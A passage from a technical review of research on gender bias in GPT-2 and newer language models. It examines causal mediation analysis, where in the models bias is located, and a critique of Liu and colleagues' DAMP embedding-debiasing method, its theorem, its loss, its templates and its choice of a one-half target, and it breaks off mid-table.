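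Suppose the embedding of "nurse" encoded only that the person cares for patients, and the transformer layers had learned to predict "she" after words about caring. Replacing that embedding with the one for "man" would still shift the model's pronoun predictions, even though the stereotype would be in the layers. A large indirect effect at the embedding therefore doesn't show which part of the model holds the bias, because any word's influence has to enter through its embedding.

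The result does support the more modest claim that editing the embedding of "nurse" can in principle change everything the model does with the word, including what the layers do, since all of it starts from that embedding. These experiments do not test whether such an edit leaves the model's other uses of the word intact.

The pattern also varies between models. Vig and colleagues ran the professions test on five others: Transformer-XL and XLNet, which like GPT-2 predict text in sequence, and BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks. None of them had a strong effect in the embedding that dropped off as sharply as in GPT-2. In most, the effect declined gradually and unevenly through the layers, and in Transformer-XL it rose over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

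The total effects were also smaller, ranging from 0.7 in the base version of XLNet to 36 in Transformer-XL. The larger version of BERT had a smaller effect on this test than the base version (1.8 compared with 3.7), as did the larger version of RoBERTa (1.8 compared with 29.6).

On the pronoun puzzles, the attention heads transmitted more than half of the effect in every GPT-2 model except the distilled one. The rest went through other components, possibly including the embeddings of "he" and "she", which may make some continuations more likely regardless of the occupation. Editing the embedding of "nurse" could change which words the heads attend to without changing the heads' parameters.

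Gender-neutral language gave a third pattern. The edit replaced the profession with "person", and the outcome was based on the probability of "they". The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, reports that only about 30 of the 100 strongest neurons in the small model were in the embedding or first layer, with the others spread over layers up to the ninth. The test is hard to interpret because "they" can also refer to several people, as when an accountant says that "they" need to pay taxes. Still, if the result is roughly right, embedding edits that balance "he" and "she" may do little to make the model use "they" for one person.

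### Where debiasing changed the model

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the same analysis to the small GPT-2 model after debiasing it with each of two methods that update the whole model. One continues training on text with the genders swapped. The other continues training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so weakens the associations between words. With both methods, the indirect effects of the strongest neurons changed most in the first two layers, counting the embedding as one of them.

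Jeoung and Diesner conclude that harmful associations may originate in the embedding. But they used the same kind of text edit as Vig and colleagues, so the embedding was bound to stand out before debiasing and had the most room to change.

Their total effects also need careful interpretation. The overall figure fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout, but further training on a toxicity-detection task, without debiasing, lowered it to 0.12. A model may therefore score well on this measure only because training on another task has disrupted its pronoun predictions. The starting value of 2.87 is hard to reconcile with the 112.3 that Vig and colleagues found for the same model, even allowing for Jeoung and Diesner's use of only four templates. It is also lower than the published values for both male professions (3.96) and female professions (30.23), so it cannot be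 an ordinary average of the two.

They then measured what debiasing did to accuracy on two sets of online comments, which they treat as toxicity-detection tasks:

| Model and data | No debiasing | Gender-swapped text | More dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Jigsaw | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| GPT-2, RtGender | 0.698 | 0.716 | 0.703 |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.944 | 0.919 | 0.949 |
| BERT, RtGender | 0.570 | 0.747 | 0.558 |

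With gender-swapped text, both models lost 2 to 2.5 percentage points on Jigsaw but improved on RtGender. Dropout made little difference anywhere. Jigsaw is the more relevant dataset because its labels mark toxic comments, while RtGender's labels record the gender of a post's author. Without error margins, it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are meaningful. At least on this task, debiasing did not greatly harm GPT-2's performance.

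Swapped text did not clearly remove the bias either. It lowered GPT-2's score from 56.9 to 55.0 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests preference for stereotyped sentences and has an ideal score of 50. But on one version of SEAT, the test of associations in sentence representations, it raised the effect size from about zero to 0.86.

### The search in newer models

Both studies used models from 2018 and 2019. Researchers have since looked for gender bias in larger, newer models, and they disagree about where in the models it is.

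Several results point to the early layers. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the experiment closest to the original design, which copied a female profession's internal values into a sentence about a male one, or the reverse, in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Copying values from layers 1 to 6 reversed the preference between "he" and "she" in many samples. The test used only five random pairs. The earlier objection also applies, because copying values this early is close to replacing the word itself. *BiasEdit* (2025) likewise traced bias in GPT-2 Medium to lower layers, mainly their feedforward networks.

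*It's How You Ask* (2026) examined the related problem of how gender-associated phrasing in a prompt affects the answer. Across 1,034 pairs of prompts, replacing values in layers 0 to 7 of a 28-layer model changed the output most. The effect declined only gradually in later layers and was still about 83% of the maximum at layer 22.

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) studied the connections between components rather than the components themselves. It replaced each profession with "broadcaster", the word for which the models' predictions were most gender-neutral, and estimated how much each connection contributed to the probability of male words. The important connections were mostly in layers 2 to 6 in small GPT-2, in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 in large GPT-2, and in layers 0 to 11 and the last two layers in Llama-2. The paper describes the bias as highly localised,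 but reducing its bias measure by 90% required removing up to 40% of the connections in small GPT-2 and Llama-2, and up to 60% in large GPT-2.

Even these locations changed after further training on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with the test sentences. Disrupting the important connections in Llama-2 lowered gender bias by 25% to 29%, but it also lowered scores for judging grammar by 6% to 7% and scores for recognising names by 4% to 6%. In the large GPT-2 model, bias fell by less than 3% while the grammar score fell by 6% to 10%.

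*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, a student thesis by D'Souza (2026), trained a classifier to tell the stereotyped word from the anti-stereotyped one in StereoSet's gender items, using only the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier may have picked up something simpler than bias, such as a tendency for unpleasant words to be the stereotyped ones. Switching off individual embedding dimensions changed the likelihood of stereotyped text by less than 1%. Switching off about 400 influential neurons in the attention heads moved the model's average stereotype score only from 55.97 to 55.85. D'Souza's explanation is that the information is spread over many neurons and that later layers can recover it from the embedding.

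Other work finds gender information later in the network. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a classifier could extract a person's gender from biographies processed by BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Extraction became harder through most of the layers but was easiest in the last one. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that in models that also process images, occupations such as nurse lean female from the early layers, most strongly 70% to 80% of the way through. These are correlations, so the models may not use the information at those depths.

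*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that a model's internal representation of a first name's gender can shift with the occupation mentioned alongside it. A name's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the transformer layers must produce this shift.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the recent studies. The researchers gave models short texts that refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model had to choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" follows the stereotype. In each layer they tested, the researchers searched for a set of directions in the model's activations that carried the stereotype. They then checked whether replacing the activations along those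 directions with ones from another text changed the answer as predicted.

The best layer was 2 in the smallest OLMo-2 model, 7 in Qwen2.5-7B, 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 15 in Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper's table gives layer 14, but its text gives layer 0. At these layers, the transplant produced the predicted pronoun in 60% to 90% of cases.

Stereotypes were one of three influences on the choice, along with repetition of the latest pronoun and recall of the pronoun the text had given the technician. A simple combination of the three closely matched the models' pronoun probabilities, with similarity scores from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The directions for the stereotype overlapped heavily with those for correct recall, which Trinley and colleagues attribute to attention heads that retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Weakening this shared mechanism to reduce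 the stereotype could therefore also make a model worse at recalling which pronoun a person uses.

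## The total direct effect of biased embeddings

Most experiments on GPT-2's gender bias change the trained model's input, but Liu and colleagues keep the text the same and imagine a model with different parameters. For "The nurse said that", their total direct effect (TDE) is the difference between the model's actual pronoun share and the share it would produce if the embedding of "nurse" were unbiased and the transformer layers stayed the same.

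### The causal graph

The graph has five variables. D is the training data, with its imbalance between men and women. W is the occupation word in the text, X is its embedding, K stands for the parameters of the transformer layers, and Y is the gender prediction. Arrows run from D to X and from D to K, because training determines both. Another runs from W to X, because the model looks up the word's row in the embedding matrix. X and K produce Y.

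In the first version of the preprint, from November 2022, Liu and colleagues list three routes from the data to the prediction:

- D → X → Y: the data distort the embedding, which shifts the prediction.
- D → K → Y: the data distort the layers, for example so that attention goes to the wrong words.
- D → X → K → Y: the layers amplify the embedding's error because they keep drawing on the embedding during prediction.

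The amplification route requires an arrow from X to K, because K can mediate the effect of X on Y only if X influences K. The text of the June 2023 revision describes only the path D → X → Y in detail and says that X and K together determine Y.

### Four combinations of parameters

Let x and k be the parameters the model actually has, and x₀ and k₀ the "correct" ones, which would produce no gender bias. If Y is 1 for "he" and 0 for "she", its expected value E[Y] is the pronoun share. The definitions are then

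TE = E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀]

TDE = E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k]

NIE = E[Y | x₀, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀].

The invented numbers from the aspirin example can serve as pronoun shares for an occupation such as "doctor". The biased embedding replaces the drug, and the biased layers replace the aspirin.

| | Unbiased layers (k₀) | Biased layers (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased embedding (x₀) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
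| Biased embedding (x) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

As before, the total effect is 0.30, the TDE is 0.25 and the NIE is 0.05. Correcting only the embedding would lower the share from 0.80 to 0.55, leaving the NIE as the remaining bias. The natural direct effect (NDE) is only 0.10 because it compares the two embeddings in a model whose layers are already unbiased.

The TDE has a practical advantage over the NDE because its formula does not contain k₀. Nobody knows what unbiased layers would look like, and it is hard to say which of their behaviors count as bias. Suppose that the share is 0.5 + 0.3gr, where g is how male the embedding is and r is how strongly the layers turn such information into a pronoun. With g = r = 1, the share is 0.80. An unbiased embedding has g = 0, which gives a TDE of 0.30 whatever r would be in an unbiased model. The NDE depends on that value of r. Completing "The woman said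 that" requires r, so one could argue that r = 1 is correct, in which case the NDE is also 0.30. If r is instead considered part of the bias and set to zero in the unbiased model, the NDE is zero.

The total direct effect (TDE) still requires x₀, which nobody has either. In the aspirin trial, researchers could observe two of the four cells. Here they can observe only one, the 0.80, by running the model. The 0.50 is an assumption about what an unbiased model would do, and Liu and colleagues assume a value for the cell with x₀ and k when they estimate the TDE.

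Repeating the Pythia developers' experiment with balanced pronouns, then swapping embeddings, could approximate the missing cells. The repeated experiment would produce two fully trained copies of a model that share a checkpoint. One could then move the occupation embeddings from one copy into the other and measure the pronoun share. The shared checkpoint matters because two models trained from different random parameters encode words in incompatible ways.

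### Changing the model instead of the text

The usual analysis, such as that of Vig and colleagues, measures the effect of editing the text while the trained network stays the same. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design, for example by changing "she" to "he" in "The technician told the customer that she".

Liu and colleagues treat a change in the model's own parameters as the cause. Replacing x with x₀ still resembles a text edit, because the network receives a different list of numbers at the position of "nurse", as if someone had replaced the word with an invented one that meant the same but had no gender association.

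The two approaches differ more in what they hold fixed. To measure a direct effect, Vig and colleagues fix an activation, such as the value of one neuron. Liu and colleagues fix the parameters in K but let the activations in every layer change with the new embedding, so their "direct" effect passes through all 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2. Vig and colleagues would call the full effect of the same embedding change a total effect.

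This also explains the amplification in D → X → K → Y. If the layers amplify an error in the embedding during prediction, this changes their activations but not their parameters. The amplification is therefore part of x's effect in the presence of k, which the TDE already includes.

Some evidence suggests that such joint effects are substantial in GPT-2. Yan and colleagues intervened on pairs of components in GPT-2 small and subtracted the sum of the two separate effects from the joint effect. The joint effect could be larger or smaller than the sum, both for attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, tested on Winobias, and for pairs of feedforward layers, tested on the professions. They conclude that linear approximations do not hold in general. However, these interactions were among components within the layers, while the difference between the TDE and the NDE depends on the interaction between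 the embedding and the layers' parameters.

### Is K a mediator?

In a trained model, changing X does not change K. Overwriting the embedding of "nurse", for example, leaves every parameter in the layers as it was. The whole effect of that change is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, so with X as the cause, the total effect equals the TDE and the indirect effect is zero. The 0.30 is the joint effect of changing two sets of parameters.

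In the first version, Liu and colleagues state in a lemma that the model's bias equals the total effect of X on Y. That would be true only if K changed to k₀ whenever X changed to x₀. The 2023 revision drops the lemma and describes the total effect as the bias from errors in both X and K. This description is more accurate, but the revision keeps the names TDE and NIE, which still suggest that K mediates the effect of X.

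X can influence K during training. Each update to the layers depends on the current embeddings, so a model with neutral embeddings from the start would end up with different layers. Those layers would probably not be k₀, because the training text would still have "she" after mentions of nurses, and the layers might learn the association that the embeddings lacked. K also influences X, because each update to the embeddings depends on the current layers. A causal graph without loops could represent this mutual influence only with separate nodes for X and K at every training step.

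The graph makes more sense with the training data as the cause and X and K as parallel mediators. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* splits the total effect in this kind of graph into ten components. Seven of them are zero here, since training data can affect a finished model's predictions only through its parameters. In the example, the other three are the effect through X alone (0.10), the effect through K alone (0.05) and the interaction between X and K (0.15). They add up to 0.30, and the TDE is the effect through X plus the interaction. So the quantity has a sensible meaning as the effect of the imbalanced data through the embeddings, with the layers left biased. It just isn't a direct effect of the data:

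| Quantity | Value | With X as cause and K as mediator | With D as cause and X as mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y given x, k] − E[Y given x₀, k] | 0.25 | Total direct effect | Total indirect effect |
| E[Y given x₀, k] − E[Y given x₀, k₀] | 0.05 | Natural indirect effect | Natural direct effect |

Pearl's more general definition, the path-specific effect, suits this graph. A change in the cause passes only along chosen arrows, and everything else behaves as if the cause had kept its old value. If balanced data become imbalanced and the change reaches only the embedding, the share rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If imbalanced data become balanced and the change reaches only the embedding, the share falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Debiasing a trained model corresponds to the second change, which is a good reason to prefer the TDE for this purpose.

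If X did shape K during training, the graph would have the ordered mediators that Daniel and colleagues study. The NIE of 0.05 would then combine the effects along D → K → Y and D → X → K → Y. Separating these effects would require knowing what the layers would look like if they were trained on imbalanced text with neutral embeddings.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

According to Theorem 3.1 in the 2023 revision, the incorrect embeddings can be adjusted alone, without affecting K. Liu and colleagues prove this by splitting the total effect:

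TE = E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀]

= (E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k]) + (E[Y | x₀, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀])

= TDE + NIE.

The second line subtracts E[Y | x₀, k] and adds it back. In the example, 0.30 becomes (0.80 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.50). Replacing 0.55 with any other number would give the same total. For example, (0.80 − 7) + (7 − 0.50) is also 0.30. The equation is therefore an identity that holds for every model and every choice of x₀ and k₀.

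The theorem is true, but for a simpler reason. The embeddings and the layers' parameters are separate sets of numbers, so a programmer can change one and leave the other alone. The proof does not add to this, and it works equally well with the roles reversed:

TE = (E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x, k₀]) + (E[Y | x, k₀] − E[Y | x₀, k₀]).

By the same reasoning, one could adjust K alone without affecting X. But Liu and colleagues blame changes to K for the damage that other debiasing methods do, so being able to split the total effect can't be what protects a model's performance. Every term in the proof is an expected pronoun share, and none measures grammar, factual knowledge or perplexity, so the claim that performance is preserved needs separate support.

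In the first version, Liu and colleagues also state that the TDE is independent of K. This is wrong because k appears in both terms of the TDE, and replacing k with k₀ in the example would reduce the effect from 0.25 to 0.10. However, a method can minimise the TDE by changing only X.

After the theorem, the 2023 revision makes three claims that the proof does not support. The first is that biased embeddings alone cause the TDE. In the example, 0.15 of the 0.25 TDE arises only because the layers are also biased.

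A biased embedding can be farther from the correct one than another biased embedding and still have a smaller TDE, because the distance includes all differences between the embeddings, even those that have nothing to do with pronouns. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers and a model's pronoun share is 0.5 plus 0.2 times the first number. If the correct embedding is (0, 0), the embedding (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 and has a TDE of 0.20. The embedding (0.5, 5) is about five times as far away but has a TDE of only 0.10.

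Finally, Liu and colleagues claim that the embedding that minimises the TDE is the one that avoids gender bias. In the two-number example, every embedding of the form (0, b) has a TDE of zero, and some of these could represent the word poorly. For a single sentence in the smallest GPT-2, requiring a TDE of zero puts one condition on the embedding's 768 numbers, which usually leaves many solutions.

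### Biases that cancel

Liu and colleagues define the total effect in two lines that do not quite match. The first is the absolute difference between the model's prediction and the unbiased one, while the second, E[Y | x, k] − E[Y | x₀, k₀], keeps the sign. The two agree only if the model leans towards "he" or has no bias. For "The nurse said that", where GPT-2's pronoun share is 0.12, the first gives 0.38 and the second −0.38.

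Absolute values are useful for averaging over occupations, because otherwise a bias of +0.30 for one and −0.30 for another would average to zero. But they conceal the direction of a bias, and the split into TDE and NIE depends on direction. Suppose that a biased embedding raises the pronoun share by 0.10 and biased layers lower it by 0.10:

| | Unbiased layers (k₀) | Biased layers (k) |
|---|---|---|
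| Unbiased embedding (x₀) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Biased embedding (x) | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The total effect is zero because two real effects cancel, a TDE of 0.10 and an NIE of −0.10, as in Pearl's birth-control pill example. A test of this model's predictions would show no bias, but correcting the embedding would move the share from 0.50 to 0.40 and introduce bias.

In general, correcting only the embedding leaves a bias the size of the NIE. This reduces the bias if the TDE and the NIE have the same sign, or if they have opposite signs and the TDE is more than twice as large in magnitude. With a TDE of 0.25 and an NIE of −0.15, for example, the correction would increase the size of the bias from 0.10 to 0.15.

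Some components of GPT-2 counteract others. Vig and colleagues found many neurons and attention heads that reduced the effect of their text edit, and Yan and colleagues interpret negative values on their bias measure as a sign that components store anti-stereotypical information. Neither team compared the embeddings as a whole with the layers as a whole.

Cancellation seems most likely for occupations that people associate with women, if the layers tend to favour "he" when the context gives no cue. Suppose that GPT-2's layers gave a pronoun share of 0.60 (an invented figure) for an occupation with an unbiased embedding. The share of 0.12 for "nurse" would then be 0.50 plus a TDE of −0.48 and an NIE of +0.10. Correcting the embedding would raise the share to 0.60, which is much closer to 0.50. But if an occupation had a weaker female association and a share of exactly 0.50, the same correction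 would also raise its share to 0.60, and a prediction that had looked unbiased would now favour men.

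## How the effect is measured and minimised

Liu and colleagues turned the formula for the total direct effect (TDE) into DAMP (called C4D in the first version of the preprint), a procedure that edits one occupation word at a time. For each occupation, GPT-2 generates 500 templates. A program computes the pronoun share after each template, and an optimiser adjusts the occupation word's embedding to bring the shares closer to one half.

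### Writing the templates

Every template for "nurse" starts as "the nurse". GPT-2 samples a next word, and samples again if that word is on a list of gendered words. The program adds the first word that isn't on the list. After each addition, the program checks the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word, and stops once both exceed 0.08 or the text reaches 15 words.

The threshold is meant to ensure that a pronoun is a plausible continuation. After "the nurse walked into the", neither pronoun is likely, so the share would depend on two tiny probabilities. The word list rules out texts such as "the nurse kissed her husband because", where the pronoun depends on more than the occupation. As printed, though, the algorithm also returns texts that reach the length limit without passing the threshold, so some of the 500 templates may end where no pronoun would naturally follow.

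### From pronoun shares to a loss

For a single template t, Liu and colleagues compute

TDE_t = |1/2 − pronoun share after t|,

and the TDE of the occupation is the average over its 500 templates. A share of 0.8 gives 0.30, and so does a share of 0.2.

The optimiser works with a different function of the share s, based on entropy:

loss = 1 + s log₂ s + (1 − s) log₂ (1 − s).

At a share of 0.8, the two products are 0.8 × (−0.322) = −0.258 and 0.2 × (−2.322) = −0.464. They sum to −0.722, so the loss is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. At a share of 0.5, each product is −0.5, so the loss is zero.

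| Pronoun share | Distance from 1/2 (TDE) | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.278 |
| 0.12 ("The nurse said that") | 0.38 | 0.471 |

The TDE and the loss are both zero when the share is 0.5, but the loss grows much faster as the share moves away from that point. Tripling the distance from 0.10 to 0.30 makes the loss almost ten times as large, so the most lopsided templates have the most influence on the optimisation. Suppose one embedding gives a share of 0.7 on every template, while another gives 0.5 on half of them and 0.9 on the rest. Both have a TDE of 0.20, but the first has a loss of 0.12 and the second 0.27.

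(Liu and colleagues write "log" without a base. Only base 2 makes the loss zero at one half. With natural logarithms it would be 0.31 there, which would not change which share is best.)

### Searching for a new embedding

Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, adjusts each occupation's embedding over 100 steps. At each step, the program runs all 500 templates through GPT-2, averages the loss, and calculates how a small change in each number of the embedding would affect that average. Adam then changes the numbers to lower the loss, using a learning rate of 0.002. The parameters of the transformer layers stay fixed.

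To keep the word's meaning, Liu and colleagues want the new embedding x̂ to stay within some distance of the original x. They don't know what distance is safe, so they add a penalty instead:

total = average loss + 1000 × ‖x̂ − x‖².

The last factor is the squared distance between the two embeddings.

A weight of 1000 is very restrictive. For an occupation with a share of 0.8 on every template, the total starts at 0.278 because the penalty is initially zero. Any embedding with a lower total must have a penalty below 0.278, and so a distance below √(0.278/1000), or 0.017. Spread evenly over the 768 numbers of an embedding in the smallest GPT-2, this is about 0.0006 per number. A typical early step of Adam at this learning rate changes each number by up to about 0.002, so a single step could overshoot the limit.

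The preprint's printed algorithm averages the loss over the templates, but the equation in its text sums it. Summing over 500 templates makes the same penalty 500 times weaker relative to the bias term and raises the limit from 0.017 to 0.37. These limits are calculated from the published settings and are not reported distances. Anyone who reimplements DAMP from the description could therefore get either a barely noticeable edit or a much larger one.

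### Words that share a piece

The token that "jeweler" and "entertainer" share is evidently the ending "er". DAMP produces a different new version of this ending for each word, but the final model can store only one, so Liu and colleagues use the average.

After averaging, neither "jeweler" nor "entertainer" has the ending that the optimiser found for it. If the two edits moved the ending equally far in opposite directions, the average would be the original ending, and both words would lose that part of their correction. The new ending is also used in every other word that GPT-2 spells with this token, whether or not the word is an occupation.

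How often this happens depends on the occupation list. Liu and colleagues say they used the vocabulary of Vig and colleagues, but the printed list contains only single-token words and doesn't include "jeweler" or "entertainer", so Liu and colleagues presumably worked from a longer version.

### What the templates measure

Liu and colleagues illustrate DAMP with the prompt "The nurse said that", but this prompt would fail DAMP's filter because "he" has a probability of only 3.1% after it.

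The filter requires "he" and "she" each to have a probability above 8%, so it tends to exclude the contexts in which the model is most biased. If the two pronouns together have a probability of 30%, a context passes only if each pronoun's share of that total lies between 0.27 and 0.73. A share as low as 0.12 can pass only if the pronouns' combined probability is about two thirds or more. No template that passes can have a TDE above 0.42. DAMP therefore probably underestimates the bias of strongly stereotyped occupations, and it fits the new embedding to contexts where the bias is milder.

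Letting GPT-2 write the templates has the advantage that the texts look like ordinary prose and not like a test, which matters because the wording of a prompt can affect the measured bias. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six newer models about people with attributes such as a moustache or long hair, varying whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. These changes shifted most models' pronoun probabilities by about 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 (the same probabilities) to 1 (no overlap), typically towards "they" and away from "he". *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in BERT-large, where one set of templates showed an association between gender and traits such as empathy and another showed none.

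A model that writes its own templates can write its stereotypes into them. A text that starts with "the nurse" may go on to mention frightened children, and one that starts with "the mechanic" may mention a truck. These details may influence the model's choice of pronoun even though they contain no gendered words. DAMP attributes the whole imbalance to the occupation's embedding, including any part that comes from the other words.

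Liu and colleagues measure each share's distance from one half before averaging, so deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Using 500 templates therefore does less to even out differences in wording than it would if they averaged the shares first.

*Prejudice and Volatility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from an overlapping team, compares two example models. One gives men a share of 0.6 in each of three contexts, and the other gives them shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.65. Only the first leans towards men overall, but DAMP would assign both the same TDE because their average distance from one half is 0.10.

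The 2024 paper separates the two problems, calling the consistent lean "prejudice" and the variation between contexts "volatility". For two genders, its overall score is exactly twice DAMP's average distance. GPT-2 scores 0.416 on contexts from Wikipedia, equivalent to an average distance of 0.21. Prejudice accounts for 0.20 of this and volatility for only 0.01. These figures are not directly comparable with DAMP's because they cover more gendered words than "he" and "she", but they suggest that deviations cancelling out are a small problem for GPT-2. In ALBERT, a blank-filling model, volatility makes up almost a quarter of the score.

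The pronoun share also ignores every word other than "he" and "she". The loss is zero if both have a probability of 30%, but also if both have 0.1% and the model almost never uses either pronoun for nurses. The loss does not reward "they". In the distilled GPT-2 that Vig and colleagues tested, the probability of "they" after "The [occupation] said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%. An edit could raise or lower this probability without changing the measured TDE.

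### One half in place of an unknown

Calculating the TDE requires E[Y | x₀, k], the share with an unbiased embedding and the biased layers. This share is unobservable, so Liu and colleagues replace it with one half "for the sake of simplicity", reasoning that a gender-neutral occupation should not influence the predicted gender.

Even if that is right, the share need not be one half. If GPT-2's layers favoured "he" by 60 to 40 for every occupation, the prediction would be independent of the occupation, but the share would be 0.6.

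One half is also the value that Liu and colleagues assign to a model with no bias at all, E[Y | x₀, k₀]. Using it for both outcomes has these consequences:

measured TDE = |E[Y | x, k] − 1/2| = measured TE

measured NIE = |1/2 − 1/2| = 0.

The procedure therefore cannot distinguish the total direct effect (TDE) from the total effect (TE), and it sets the natural indirect effect (NIE) to zero before any measurement.

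In the invented "doctor" example, the true TDE is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, but DAMP's formula gives 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

This also changes where the optimiser stops. An unbiased embedding would bring the share down to 0.55, and DAMP would still measure a TDE of 0.05. To remove it, the optimiser has to push the embedding past x₀ until "doctor" is slightly biased towards female, which offsets the male bias of the layers. If the share falls linearly as the embedding changes, the edit must be 20% longer than the distance from x to x₀. In a model with unbiased layers, the resulting embedding would give a share of 0.48.

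For occupations associated with women, the error can go the other way. Suppose again that the layers would give "nurse" a share of 0.60 with an unbiased embedding. The size of the true TDE is then 0.48, but DAMP measures 0.38, and the optimiser stops before it reaches x₀. The embedding keeps some of its female association, which compensates for the layers' bias towards "he".

Using one half as the target instead of x₀ may well be better for people who use the model, because the purpose is to balance the pronouns, and an exact correction to x₀ would leave the doctor at 0.55 and the nurse at 0.60. It also avoids the problem of biases that cancel, because DAMP leaves a word alone if its share is already 0.50. However, the result is not an estimate of how much of the bias comes from the embedding.

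Freezing the layers is therefore all that separates the two effects in practice. DAMP minimises the total effect and allows only the embedding to change. By this formula, freezing the embedding and training the layers on the same loss would also count as minimising the "TDE".

Liu and colleagues nevertheless use the distinction to explain why DAMP reduces bias less than other methods in some tests. They suggest that the NIE is large in those tests and that DAMP doesn't address it. But the loss doesn't exclude the NIE. Other explanations are at least as likely, such as the strong penalty, the limited number of steps, or test sentences that differ from the templates.

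It seems feasible to estimate the missing outcome roughly by putting a neutral word such as "person" into the same templates and using the resulting share in place of one half. The embedding of "person" may itself lean towards one gender, so averaging over several neutral words would be safer. This would at least allow the NIE to be nonzero.

### Equality or the labour market

Choosing one half as the target is a moral decision as well as a technical one. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) defines bias as a deviation from whatever distribution suits the application. It compares an equal split with the actual proportions of men and women in US jobs. Dental assistants, for example, are 8% men and 92% women, so a model that gives each gender a share of 0.5 is unbiased by the first standard but heavily biased by the second.

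They argue that a real-world target helps when factual accuracy matters, as in fact-checking or some medical uses. They also warn that labour statistics often reflect systemic inequality, so using them as a target should be justified case by case. The argument from accuracy is stronger for a question like "What proportion of dental assistants are men?", which has a factual answer, than for a prompt like "The dental assistant said that", which is about one person whose correct pronoun the statistics cannot determine.

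The equal target makes the model's predictions less accurate. Suppose that GPT-2's share of 0.12 for the nurse matches the text it has to predict. Moving the share to 0.5 then adds an average of 0.471 bits of error for every "he" or "she" in that position. This equals DAMP's loss for the sentence, because the loss measures how much information the imbalance contains. Such pronouns are rare, and if they made up one token in a thousand, perplexity would rise by only about 0.03%. A target based on labour statistics would avoid this added error only if texts mentioned men and women in the same proportions as the workforce.

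In principle, one could run DAMP with a different target for each occupation, but the template filter would make this difficult. A dental assistant template at the real-world share of 0.08 could pass only if the two pronouns together had nearly all of the probability.

Choosing a target has become more complicated with newer models, because many overshoot it. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four versions of the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers of unstated gender. Each training stage after the first raised the odds of a female character, which ended at 3.14 times their original level. The models wrote about women more often than US labour statistics would suggest in all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations. They still followed stereotypes, making secretaries women far more often than carpenters.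 Gadhia and colleagues use the statistics as a reference point and say that models need not match them.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar pattern across 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of them, and men did in only 5. *Prejudice and Volatility*, by contrast, found that 11 of 12 mostly older models leaned towards men in nearly all careers. The two papers tested different models, and *Prejudice and Volatility* used next-word probabilities instead of finished stories.

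Finished text can also be more one-sided than the probabilities behind it. A model that gives "he" a share of 0.54 for doctors would match a workforce that is 46% women, but if it always picked the likelier pronoun, it would call every doctor "he". In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), two of four models gave every profile in the typical occupation the same gender, and three of the four made most doctors women. Neither target for the pronoun share guarantees a realistic gender mix in the text a model writes.

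### What training towards a target did to performance

Shrestha and Srinivasan also trained models towards each target. They used 225 professions and tested on professions and sentence templates that the models had not seen during this training. DAMP has no equivalent test, since it changes only the words on its list. They measure bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's split matches the target and grows the further the split is from it. DAMP's entropy loss is the same kind of quantity, with the two distributions in reverse order and one half as the target.

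In three blank-filling models from the BERT family, training towards equality removed more than 99% of the measured bias. The models' error in predicting hidden words rose by 2% to 15%, and their GLUE scores hardly changed. The real-world target was harder to reach. The version that best protected performance reduced bias by 60% to 67% and raised the error by 5% to 28%, with the largest rise in the largest model.

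AttenD, an older method that evens out a model's attention to male and female words, also removed nearly all of the measured bias, but it raised the error of BERT-base on Wikipedia text from 0.44 to 10.8. That is about as bad as guessing at random among the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. AttenD's developers had reported that GLUE scores held up, which supports Meade and colleagues' suspicion that GLUE can miss serious damage.

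Two Llama models, which predict the next word as GPT-2 does, had almost no bias to begin with by the equal standard. Against the real-world target their scores were 0.123 and 0.118, and training cut these by more than half:

| Model | Bias before and after | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | Perplexity on GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.123 → 0.057 | 16.9 → 17.4 | 30.6 → 32.4 |
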